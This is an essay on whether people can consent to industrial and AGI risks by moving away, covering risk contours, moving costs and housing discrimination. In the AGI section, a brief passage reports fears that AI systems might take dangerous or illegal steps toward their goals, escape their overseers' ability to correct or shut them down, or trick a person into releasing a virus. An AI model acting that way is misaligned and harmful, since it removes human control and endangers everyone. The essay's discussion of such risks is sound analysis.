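# Moving Away from Danger: Exit from Industrial Hazards and Its Absence in AGI Risk

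## The claim that people near a hazard could move away

People who live beside a chemical plant, below a dam or near a nuclear power station face a risk that people elsewhere mostly avoid. A common defence of this arrangement is that they can leave. On this view, they may have good reasons to stay, such as low rent or parents nearby, but nobody forces them to, so they have chosen to take the risk.

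The argument is reversed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their own researchers think it could kill everyone. People who object to that risk could not escape it by moving. Some people conclude that whoever builds AGI imposes a risk on all of humanity without consent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, one of these companies, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His complaint is about whose lives are at stake as much as about the odds.

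### Exit, refusal and consent

*Exit* means ending or sharply reducing one's own exposure to a risk by leaving the area it affects, while the risky activity continues. A couple exits when they sell their house beside a chlorine plant and move forty miles away. The plant still makes chlorine, and whoever bought the house now lives next to it.

*Refusal* is the power to stop the activity. A patient has this power over an operation, since the surgeon does not operate unless she agrees. The couple never had it over the chlorine works. They could either live with the risk or pay to move away, and the owners had set those terms before the couple chose.

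*Risk imposition* means exposing other people to a chance of harm, even if no one intends harm and no one is injured. For example, someone who drives down a residential street imposes a small risk on the people walking there.

Consent takes several forms, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- *Express consent* is agreement that a person actually gives, in words or by a vote, to a specified act. A skydiver signs a form that names the jump and its dangers.
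- *Tacit consent* is agreement read from silence or from staying, where objecting was possible and the meaning of silence was clear. The chair of a meeting proposes to finish at five, asks for objections and hears none.
- *Implied consent* is agreement that others infer from a person's choices in a similar situation, such as other risks the person accepts. A planner reasons that a man who rides a motorcycle to work would not mind the much smaller risk from a gas main under his street.
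- *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they have given it. A surgeon operates on an unconscious crash victim because the victim would agree if awake.

A person gives express or tacit consent by doing something, even if that is only keeping quiet at the right moment. Implied and hypothetical consent are inferred by someone else, so they can be attributed to the motorcyclist even if they have never heard of the gas main.

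*Collective authorisation* is a decision made through a legitimate public procedure that binds even those who disagree with it. If a city council licenses a fuel depot after a public hearing, the decision binds a resident who spoke against the depot, even though she has not agreed to it.

### Avoiding a risk, agreeing to it, and being entitled to impose it

The claim that people near a hazard could move away bears on whether they can avoid the risk, whether they have consented to it, and whether it is permissible to impose it on them. People often answer one of these questions and treat the other two as settled.

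Being able to move away from a hazard is different from consenting to it. A tenant who could give notice any month can avoid the risk from the warehouse next door, but she has not consented to that risk if nobody has told her the warehouse stores explosives. A technician who signs on for the winter at an Antarctic station, knowing that no plane will come for months, has consented to the danger but cannot get away from it once the last flight leaves. He was able to refuse the risk beforehand by turning the job down, whereas a family whose street acquires a chemical plant after they have moved in never had that chance.

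Whether people can move away from a risk is a separate question from whether imposing it is permissible. Most people would say that a mine owner who saves money by leaving out the ventilation does wrong, even if every miner has signed a waiver. Hardly anyone thinks a careful driver wrongs pedestrians, although they haven't agreed to the risk and can't keep off the streets for the rest of their lives.

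### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from the plant to AGI has five steps:

1. People who live near a plant can leave.
2. Those who stay therefore accept its risk.
3. Nobody can leave the risk from AGI.
4. Therefore nobody has accepted it.
5. Therefore building AGI imposes a risk without consent.

Steps 1 and 3 are mainly empirical. Step 1 depends on what a move costs and who can pay for it, but also on a judgement about what "can" means. A family with savings can leave, but a family whose only asset is a house that nobody will buy can leave only in the sense that no guard stops them. We can use house prices to estimate how expensive leaving is, but we have to judge how expensive it can become before it stops being a real option. Step 3 depends on what the catastrophe would physically consist of and whether anywhere would be safe from it.

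Step 2 is the philosophical claim that staying amounts to tacit consent. It holds only where the residents could object and everyone understood what staying would mean. Whether most plants meet these conditions is open to dispute.

Steps 4 and 5 are philosophical too. Step 2 says that a person who can leave and stays has accepted the risk. Step 4 says that a person who cannot leave has not accepted it. This doesn't follow from step 2, because people might be able to accept a risk in some other way. A defender of the argument has to add the premise that nobody can accept a risk without a way out of it. The Antarctic technician already casts doubt on that premise, as do engineers who knowingly work on a system they think might kill them. Whether a more careful version is defensible depends on how else people can consent to a risk when nobody can leave.

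The list also doesn't establish that building AGI is wrong, which is the conclusion many people want. Step 5 describes building AGI as imposing a risk on people without their consent. Concluding that this is wrong requires the further premise that people may not impose such a risk without consent. That premise can't cover all risks, however small, because a careful driver imposes a small risk on others without their consent and does nothing wrong. The argument therefore has to take the size of the risk into account. Step 5 also depends on there being some risk, because if AGI carried no danger there would be nothing to consent to.

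### What an AGI catastrophe would be

An AGI catastrophe is human extinction, or permanent loss of human control, caused by AGI. The worry behind both is much the same. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), people set goals for AI programs, and the programs may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach them. People are also delegating more and more decisions to these programs. If a system became more capable than its overseers, and its goals conflicted with theirs, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

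Some researchers mean extinction literally. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks the most likely outcome is the death of every person. In the same report, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project described one way this could happen, in which a system much cleverer than today's tricks someone into making and releasing a lethal virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubted this because building a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and order, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised the more basic objection that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and she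 sees nothing in the doomsday prediction that anyone could prove or disprove.

The collapse of civilisation would also fall far short of human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that human populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that devastated the world's institutions would need another mechanism to reach all the survivors. This affects step 3, because the less complete the destruction, the more a person's location could matter. Permanent loss of control is different, since it could happen with everybody still alive.

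### How likely experts think it is

The most often quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 with answers collected in December 2024. The main question asked what probability respondents put on future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. It sets no deadline and does not mention AGI.

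A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

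The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest increase in researchers' fear can move the median from one round number to the next.

There are other reasons to treat the survey result with caution. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the sample was drawn. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the question in the 2023 round inflates the danger. Retellings can also omit part of the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but the respondents' figure also covers disempowerment.

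The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about AGI itself when it surveyed its standing panel of AI experts between May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to be the direct cause of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The question covers more than extinction, since a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would count, but it excludes a loss of control that kills no one.

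Definitions matter even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts' mean estimate was a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments take no new AI-specific precautions. But "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack would qualify. For extinction from AI this century, the paper cites a far lower figure of roughly 3% from an earlier forecasting tournament.

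In the newest poll, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, and more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Asked separately whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 7.8% said this was not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

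Individual estimates of AI risk range from near 0% to near 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on public lists, puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01%. TVW reports that LeCun considers centralised control of AI the greater danger. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to International Business Times, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

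Part of the spread probably comes from who is answering. The audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the figure from researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to self-selection, which may also affect the sceptical side. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The sceptics may not have met the arguments, or the people who study the arguments closely may mostly be those already worried by them.

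A 10% estimate also doesn't mean that extinction is a researcher's main concern. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites alongside the AI Impacts results, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry.

These numbers are opinions about an event without precedent, unlike the failure rate of a valve, which engineers can count. The low ones deserve the same caution as the high ones. A 0.01% chance of killing 8.3 billion people is 830,000 expected deaths, which few people would call negligible in a chemical plant. LeCun's figure probably means that he thinks it will not happen. If he is right, step 5 has no serious risk to describe, but if the median respondent to AI Impacts is anywhere near right, the risk is very large, and whether people can escape it or have consented to it becomes a practical question.

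## How risk falls with distance from a plant, reactor or dam

Moving away from a hazard helps only if the risk is lower elsewhere, and people deny that it is in the case of AGI. Risk falls with distance from most industrial sites because heat from a fire and pressure from an explosion spread over a larger area as they travel outwards, and air dilutes a cloud of gas.

The risk of death from an industrial explosion can fall steeply over a few hundred metres. The *QRA Technical Guidance* (2024) from Singapore's National Environment Agency gives a simple rule for the explosion that can follow when someone overfills a large petrol tank. Analysts assume that the explosion would kill half of the people 250 metres from the tank wall, 10% of those at 300 metres and 3% of those at 400 metres. A more exact method in the same guidance assumes that the explosion would kill everyone inside the burning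 cloud and no one outside it, because the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England produced very little pressure beyond the cloud.

### Calculating the risk at one spot

*Individual risk at a location* is the yearly probability that a given hazard kills or seriously harms a person who stays at a given spot. Analysts list the accidents that could happen at the site, multiply the yearly frequency of each by the probability that it would harm someone at that spot, and add the products:

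$$R(x) = \sum_i f_i \, p_i(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the individual risk at location $x$, $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of accident type $i$, and $p_i(x)$ is the probability that such an accident harms a person at $x$. Adding the products $f_i p_i(x)$ is accurate enough because the frequencies are so small that two accidents in one year are very unlikely.

In the formula, exit lowers a household's own $p_i$ but does not change any $f_i$. Refusal would reduce every $f_i$ to zero, for the neighbours too.

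To estimate $f_i$, analysts usually start with the frequency of an initial failure and multiply it by the chance that each safeguard also fails. Suppose an operator overfills a petrol tank once in 100 years. A large cloud forms only in still air, and NEA allows a probability of 0.1 for still air in Singapore. If the site has an independent alarm and an independent emergency shutdown, analysts normally may not assume that either fails less than one time in ten. A cloud that large will almost certainly ignite. The frequency of an explosion is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10 per million years.

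The table below applies the formula to an imaginary site. The chances of death from the tank explosion come from NEA, and all the other values are invented. The toxic gas figures include the chance that the wind is blowing towards the house.

| Accident type | Frequency per million years | Chance of death at 250 m | Chance of death at 400 m | Chance of death at 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank explosion | 10 | 50% | 3% | 0% |
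| Tank fire | 100 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic gas release | 20 | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| **Individual risk, per million per year** | | **9** | **1.3** | **0.02** |

At 250 metres the explosion accounts for more than half of the risk. By 400 metres the toxic gas accounts for most of it, and at 2 kilometres for all of it. A household that moves a short distance may therefore escape the explosion it feared but remain within reach of the gas.

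### From single spots to contours

Analysts repeat this sum for every point on a grid and then join the points of equal risk, as a map-maker joins points of equal height. If the tank explosion were the only danger, the contours would be circles, but toxic gas drifts with the wind and makes them lopsided. Pape and Nussey, in *A Basic Approach for the Analysis of Risks from Major Toxic Hazards*, therefore paid particular attention to local weather when they drew contours around a chlorine store. A house one kilometre upwind may be safer than one two kilometres downwind.

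A risk contour shows the risk at a place, regardless of who lives there. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026), prepared for Norway's civil protection directorate, defines individual risk for a hypothetical person who is always at the same point, has no protection and does not look for shelter. Analysts also ignore how many people live nearby, so the contours don't change when one family moves out and another moves in.

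The contours look more precise than they are. They move outwards if the analyst assumes that every leak is more frequent or that a lower concentration of gas is lethal. Lager asks for a description of these uncertainties but not for numbers, so a resident looking at the map cannot tell whether the true contour might run two streets further out.

The maps also assume that the plant is reasonably well run. The standard leak frequencies in the Norwegian method assume average industry practice. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive assesses the risk that remains after the operator has taken every precaution the law requires. If the operator has not maintained the alarms, the real risk may be far higher than the contour shows, and the neighbours are unlikely to know.

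### Planning zones around British chemical sites

The British system grew out of a 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough. According to HSE's *About land use planning*, the explosion killed 28 people on site and extensively damaged properties some distance away. An expert committee then recommended controls on what developers could build near such sites.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) now draws contours around each major hazard site where the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse is 10, 1 and 0.3 per million per year. A dangerous dose of gas, heat or pressure causes severe distress to everyone who receives it, sends some to hospital and kills about 1%.

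The 10-per-million contour encloses the inner zone. The middle zone runs from there to the 1-per-million contour, and the outer zone from there to the 0.3-per-million contour. When a developer applies to build in one of the zones, HSE's advice depends on how many people would be there and how easily they could get away:

| Proposed development | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
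| Factory | Not against | Not against | Not against |
| Houses | Against | Not against | Not against |
| Primary school or old people's home | Against | Against | Not against |
| Large hospital or football ground | Against | Against | Against |

HSE treats small developments more leniently and very large ones more strictly. It only advises, and the local planning authority decides after weighing safety against local needs.

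The zones do little for people who already live in them. HSE aims to limit growth in the number of people at risk, so it advises on new buildings and gives no advice on a decision the authority has already made. A family in an old terrace inside the inner zone may live on a street where HSE would advise against building new houses. Nobody has to move them, and if they want to live further from the plant, they have to arrange and pay for the move themselves.

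In Norway, the outermost zone ends where the risk of death is 0.1 per million per year, and a new regulation will require major hazard sites to calculate their risk contours from January 2027. This limit can't be compared directly with Britain's 0.3, because the British figure also counts people who survive a dangerous dose. HSE also generally allows for the protection that buildings give, while the Norwegian method assumes a person with no protection. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which country keeps new houses further away.

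### What a move does over 30 years

Suppose a household moves from the British 10-per-million contour to the 0.3-per-million contour. These yearly risks are small enough that we can multiply them by the number of years. Over 30 years, the move cuts each member's chance of receiving a dangerous dose by 97%, from about 300 per million to about 9 per million.

The same move reduces risk by only a small amount in absolute terms. A risk of 300 per million is about 1 in 3,300, so more than 99.9% of people in that position would have got through the 30 years unharmed if they had stayed. Even people who can afford to move may reasonably doubt that removing nearly all of this risk is worth the price.

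The 97% reduction also depends on when a household moves. A household that spends 15 years at the old house and 15 at the new one has a total risk of about 155 per million, only 48% less than if it had never moved, because moving doesn't remove the risk from the years already spent near the plant.

Risk also depends on where people spend their days. If one of the adults keeps a job next door to the old house and works there 40 hours a week, roughly a quarter of the week, her yearly risk is about 2.6 per million instead of 0.3. Over 30 years that comes to about 78 per million. Her risk has then fallen by 74%, while her children's has fallen by nearly 100%, provided they don't go to school near the old house.

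### Evidence from toxic plants in the United States

Risk contours cover accidents, but a plant's routine air emissions can also harm its neighbours. Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, measured how far those effects reach, using more than 1,600 openings and closings of plants with toxic emissions in Texas, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Florida.

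The study measured how house prices and newborns' health changed within half a mile or a mile of a plant when it opened or closed, then subtracted the change one to two miles away over the same period. Houses near plants are cheaper anyway, and mothers there have slightly less schooling, so simply comparing people near a plant with people further away would not isolate the plant's effect. Both areas belong to the same local job market, so any new jobs at the plant should affect them about equally. Any remaining difference is probably due to living close to the plant.

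Currie and colleagues combined readings for 84 pollutants from monitors within four miles of a plant. Levels beside an operating plant were one standard deviation above the average. This excess fell exponentially with distance and reached zero at about one mile.

Effects on newborns stopped at about the same distance. Within a mile of an operating plant, the share of babies born weighing less than 2,500 grams rose by around 3% in relative terms, from a base of about 7% of births. That is roughly one extra low-weight baby every six years at the average plant. The effect was nearly the same in the first half mile as in the second, and there was none beyond a mile.

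House prices within half a mile fell by about 11% after a plant opened, or some $14,000 for the average house, but there was little sign of a fall between half a mile and a mile. Families in that second half mile therefore faced the same effect on birthweight as those closer in, apparently without getting a cheaper house. Prices also barely recovered when a plant closed, even though the emissions had stopped, and they fell no more around plants that released more toxic chemicals. Currie and colleagues suggest that households may not know how toxic the emissions are. Buyers seem to have been reacting partly to the sight of the plant, or to fears about the soil.

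This is strong evidence that moving as little as two miles can work. But the comparison would miss a pollutant that spread evenly over the whole two-mile circle, because it would harm both areas equally and the subtraction would cancel it out. Currie and colleagues reran the comparison with homes two to four miles away and got similar results, which makes this less of a worry for pollutants that travel only a few miles. The study also provides little evidence about illnesses that take decades to appear, because it followed only infants' health.

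### Reactors

A serious reactor accident can spread radioactive material much further than a mile. Britain has dealt with this partly through siting. Since the 1960s, the government has placed new nuclear power stations only where population density is below certain thresholds, according to HSE's *Land Use Planning and the Siting of Nuclear Installations*.

The local authority sets a detailed emergency planning zone around a reactor, where immediate action such as sheltering or evacuation is planned in advance. The boundary doesn't follow a fixed level of yearly risk because, as the *REPPIR 2019 consequence assessment methodology* explains, the choice of zone has to balance the radiation dose people would avoid against the harm the protective action might do. Evacuation can kill frail people, as it did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so a larger zone isn't automatically safer.

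Less detailed plans cover a wider area, up to 30 kilometres from an operating British nuclear power station. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also asks to be consulted on new building outside the detailed zone. ONR's *Land use planning* explains that new development could make the emergency plan harder to carry out. For example, 2,000 new homes along the only road out would slow everyone's evacuation. ONR's *Land Use Planning Outer Consultation Zones* sets the consultation distance at 10 kilometres for Sellafield, 8 for Sizewell A and 3 for Portsmouth naval base.

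For its large reactors, the United States typically plans in detail for direct exposure to the radioactive plume within about 10 miles, and plans for contaminated food and water within about 50. Someone who lives 30 miles away may therefore face little danger from the outdoor air but still have to discard contaminated milk.

### Dams

Distance is a poor guide to danger below a dam. Floodwater follows the valley, so a house 500 metres from the dam but high on the hillside may stay dry while the flood destroys a house on the valley floor 20 kilometres downstream. When South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania collapsed in 1889, the water took about an hour to reach Johnstown, 14 miles away, and killed more than 2,200 people.

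Engineers therefore map where the water would go, how deep it would be and when it would arrive. The individual risk formula still applies, but $p_i(x)$ now depends mostly on how high the house is above the river and whether the people inside have time to get out. A flood moving at 10 kilometres an hour reaches a village 20 kilometres downstream in two hours. If the operator raises the alarm at once, nearly everyone can walk uphill in time, but if the dam fails at night and nobody notices for an hour and fifty minutes, the villagers have only ten minutes to get out.

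Distance from a dam helps mainly by giving people time to escape, which they can use only if they are warned. The Norwegian guidelines for chemical sites require analysts to assume that people stay put, but making that assumption for a dam would leave out much of what determines who survives. A household may not need to move far, because moving 300 metres up the hillside can protect it better than moving 20 kilometres down the valley.

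### Where moving further away helps less

Wind can carry radioactive fallout past nearby places, and rain can deposit it on distant ones. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on hill farms in Wales and Cumbria, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep from some of them until 2012. The doses were far lower than those near the reactor, so distance protected people. But within Britain the contamination depended on where it had rained, which farmers could not have predicted when choosing where to live.

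Rivers carry pollution in one direction. In 1986, firefighters' water washed pesticides from a burning Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel into the Rhine. The pesticides killed eels for hundreds of kilometres downstream, and waterworks along the river closed their intakes. A family a few kilometres upstream of the warehouse was safer from the polluted water than a family on the lower Rhine.

Some air pollution also travels much further than the toxic emissions in the American study. Currie and colleagues point out that particulate matter, the fine dust from burning fuel and from many industrial processes, can affect air quality several hundred miles from its source. Tall chimneys spread emissions over a wide area, which lowers the concentration nearby and raises it slightly for many people further away. A couple who move forty miles from a chlorine plant almost certainly escape its gas leaks,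 but the same move might only modestly reduce their exposure to particulates from a coal-fired power station. If they moved several hundred miles, they would probably be downwind of another power station.

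## What it takes to leave, and who moves in

A family that moves two miles can escape a plant's toxic emissions, but it first has to know about them, pay for the move and find somewhere else to live.

### Voluntariness as a matter of degree

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that few risks are wholly voluntary or wholly involuntary. *Bad Deaths* (Sunstein, 1997) presented evidence that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that they especially dread, cannot control or did not choose to risk. He thought some of these judgements came from confusion, because people can avoid almost any risk if they give up enough, and what matters is how much they would have to give up.

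In a companion article from the same year, *A Note on "Voluntary" versus "Involuntary" Risks*, Sunstein tied voluntariness to how hard it is to learn about a risk, what people must give up to avoid it, and the benefits that come with it. Residents of Los Angeles could escape its smog by moving, so their exposure is not entirely involuntary. But most of them would have to leave a job and friends behind, whereas a mountaineer can avoid the danger by staying at home.

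Sunstein's example of a wholly involuntary risk is an asteroid heading for the Earth. If it is large enough to devastate the whole planet, knowing about it doesn't help anyone escape, money can't buy a safe place to live, and nobody gets cheaper rent in return for the risk. Nobody has imposed the risk either, so a risk can be wholly involuntary without anyone having done wrong.

Sunstein considers the cost of avoiding a risk, but that doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose a family would have to spend $20,000 to move away from a factory's fumes, and the owner could remove the fumes with a filter that costs $200 per household. The family's exposure is partly voluntary because they could find the $20,000, but that is a poor reason for the owner not to fit the filter.

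### Pollution that people cannot see

People can't decide whether to avoid a risk they don't know about, and they often know little about air pollution. According to *Inequality, information failures, and air pollution* (Hausman and Stolper, 2021), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported monitors for ozone in about 790 of the more than 3,000 US counties in 2016, for fine particles in about 610, and for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, in only about 140.

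Without a monitor, people tend to judge the air by what they can see and smell. They may notice the sulphur compounds from a refinery but not the benzene. A 2019 report identified 188 chemicals emitted by California refineries, and few neighbours could name more than a handful of them.

Official limits can also mislead people. In 2008, the EPA cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre because of new evidence about its health effects. A careful parent who found a reading of 1.0 in 2007 would have concluded that the air was within the limit, though it contained more than six times as much lead as the EPA would soon allow.

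Hausman and Stolper used a model of housing choice to argue that this ignorance exposes poorer households to more hidden pollution than richer ones, even if all households are equally uninformed. Suppose everyone believes that pollution is half its true level. A cheap house beside the factory seems to have 10 units of pollution but has 20, while an expensive house a mile away seems to have 1 but has 2. The family in the cheap house knowingly accepted 10 units in exchange for a lower price, but it also gets 10 more that it doesn't know about, while the family in the expensive house gets only one extra unit.

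This result depends on hidden pollution being worst where visible pollution is worst. That is likely for chemicals from the same chimney, but it wouldn't hold for an odourless gas that seeped out of the ground under an expensive suburb. People can also overestimate a danger. Hausman and Stolper mention nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites that buyers still avoid after a cleanup, but they think people underestimate dangers more often.

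There is some direct evidence that people move when they learn more about a hazard. *Information, Migration, and the Value of Clean Air* found that after China unexpectedly published data on fine particles, migration became much more responsive to pollution, and the price people implicitly paid to avoid the particles nearly doubled, from 171 to 336 yuan. Some people had presumably stayed in polluted cities because they didn't know how bad the air was.

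### What a move costs

The best-known estimate of the average cost of moving is $312,000, published in 2011 by the economists John Kennan and James Walker. This is far more than a removal company charges. Ransom (2026), in *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move*, explains that the figure represents the total subjective value of staying put, including being near family and liking the place.

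Kennan and Walker inferred this value from how rarely people moved between American states, even when they could have earned more elsewhere. In a standard model of this kind, with two equally attractive places, the estimated cost of moving is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\mu} \ln \frac{m_{\text{stay}}}{m_{\text{move}}}$$

where $m_{\text{stay}}$ and $m_{\text{move}}$ are the shares of people who stay and move in a given period, and $\mu$ measures how strongly people respond to differences between places. The fewer people move, the higher the cost must be to explain why.

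Howard (2024), in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models*, found that such estimates depend heavily on modeling choices unrelated to the people who might move, such as the length of the time period. About 3% of Americans moved to another state in 2024. If the period is a year, the logarithm in the formula is about 3.5. If it is a month, only about 0.25% of people move in each period, and the logarithm rises to about 6. This makes the estimated cost about 70% higher for the same moves.

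The $312,000 also leaves out personal reasons for moving at a particular time, such as a partner's new job in another city. Howard notes that average moving costs are negative once a model includes these reasons, because people tend to move when they have something to gain.

Asking people directly gives a lower figure. Ransom describes a survey in which he and two colleagues asked Americans how likely they would be to move in various hypothetical situations. From the answers, they estimated that people would pay an average of $54,000 to avoid having to move. The respondents also described their own position:

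- 47% were "rooted", or strongly attached to where they lived. Their estimated moving cost was $155,000.
- 42% were "mobile", or open to moving if an opportunity came up. Their estimated cost was under $27,000.
- 11% were "stuck", meaning that they wanted to move but couldn't. Their estimated cost was also under $27,000.

These amounts are rough. The rooted alone would raise the overall average to nearly $73,000, so the group estimates don't exactly fit the $54,000. But the estimated costs for people who are stuck are strikingly low. They aren't especially attached to their homes, and an obstacle that a household with savings could easily overcome may be enough to keep them there. The survey covered the general population, so it doesn't show how many people living beside a chemical plant are stuck.

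Someone who moves two miles can usually keep the same job and friends, so neither $312,000 nor $54,000 is a good estimate of what it costs to get away from a plant. A short move may still mean paying more for housing every month. Hodge and Silberman used data on American moves from 2014 to 2020 and found that housing costs are a barrier even to moving between cities.

### Whether landlords reply

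Money isn't always enough to help people move. Ransom cites research on a programme that helped low-income American families move to better neighbourhoods. The programme worked only when it offered both housing vouchers and help finding a home, perhaps in part because some landlords don't answer enquiries.

Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins (2020), in *Housing Discrimination and the Toxics Exposure Gap in the United States*, tested this with invented renters. They randomly chose 19 ZIP codes near a major source of toxic air emissions. In each one, they collected every property listed on a large rental website on a given day, 2,918 in all.

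They then sent each landlord three inquiries on different days, in random order. One used a name that Americans usually read as white, such as Caleb Peterson, one used an African American name, such as DaQuan Robinson, and one used a Hispanic name, such as Isabella Lopez. They counted a response only if the landlord replied within seven days that the property was available. All three inquiries concerned the same property, so its rent or location couldn't explain why a landlord answered one name and ignored another.

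The table below gives the odds of a response relative to the odds for a white name, where 1 means equal odds. Christensen and colleagues ranked the listings within each ZIP code by the EPA's estimate of toxic concentrations in the air.

| Names | Least polluted quarter | Middle half | Most polluted quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minority names | 0.59 | 0.71 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| African American | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 (not significant) |
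| Hispanic | 0.78 | 0.92 (not significant) | 1.34 (borderline) |

Landlords in the least polluted areas therefore favoured white names, while those in the most polluted areas showed no clear preference. African American men did worst, with odds of 0.28 in the least polluted quarter. In some of the ZIP codes, Christensen and colleagues sent a second round of inquiries from the same names, and the gap widened.

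The 0.59 is an odds ratio, so Christensen and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe minority names as 41% less likely to get a response. In the least polluted quarter, white names got a response 39% of the time, which is odds of 39 to 61. Multiplying those odds by 0.59 gives minority names about a 27% chance of a response, which is 30% lower.

Even 30% is probably too high. The estimate uses only the roughly four in ten listings where the landlord answered some names and not others, so it leaves out landlords who treated everyone alike. The first inquiries that each landlord received give a ratio of 0.74, or a response rate of about 32% for minority renters. At that rate, a minority renter has to send about 3.1 inquiries for each response, compared with 2.6 for a white renter. The published estimate for minority renters is 4.3. The gap in first inquiries is still statistically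 significant, which is good evidence of discrimination, but a renter would notice it less than the published estimate suggests.

The pattern was much the same among properties with similar rents, sizes and neighbourhoods. It was weaker when Christensen and colleagues used distance from a plant instead of estimated concentrations. More than a mile away, the odds for minority names were 0.66, while within a mile there was no significant gap. For African American names, however, the difference between the nearer and farther areas could have been due to chance.

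The study has other limits:

- The main results cover 2,241 listings in 14 ZIP codes. Christensen and colleagues dropped three ZIP codes with too few listings and two where the website may have limited their messages. Putting all five back gave similar but less precise results.
- They used one website, and chose names that strongly suggest a particular race. The results may not apply to other names or to homes advertised elsewhere.
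- They measured only the first reply. A landlord who answers politely may still turn someone down after a viewing.
- They didn't observe where real renters ended up. Some people may keep searching until they find a home in a cleaner area.

The experiment also doesn't show why landlords behaved this way. University of Illinois' *How Housing Discrimination Affects Environmental Inequality* notes that it did not test whether pollution affected their replies, and that landlords may not know how polluted an area is. Whatever the reason, leaving takes a renter of color more time and effort than it takes a white renter with the same income, and some homes may not be open to them.

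### What a decision to stay reveals

Suppose a household on the British contour where the risk of a dangerous dose is 10 per million a year has found a home on the contour where it is 0.3 per million. Moving would cut each member's chance of a dangerous dose over 30 years by 291 per million. Is that worth the cost of moving?

Economists often answer such questions with the *value of a statistical life*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of roughly this size. If we count every dangerous dose as a death, the value of the move to one person is

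$$\$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000291 = \$2{,}910$$

That is $97 a year, and the total for a family of four is $11,640. A dangerous dose kills about 1% of the people who receive it, so counting every dose as a death almost certainly overstates the benefit, even though some people would receive more than the minimum dangerous dose.

A 5% estate agent's fee on a $250,000 house is $12,500, which alone is more than the move is worth to the family. Renters avoid that fee but may pay more each month. In the ZIP codes that Christensen and colleagues studied, average rents were $278 a month lower in the most polluted quarter than in the least polluted. Better housing accounts for some of that difference. But a renter who had to pay all of it would spend an extra $3,336 in a single year, which is more than the 30-year reduction in accident risk is worth to one person.

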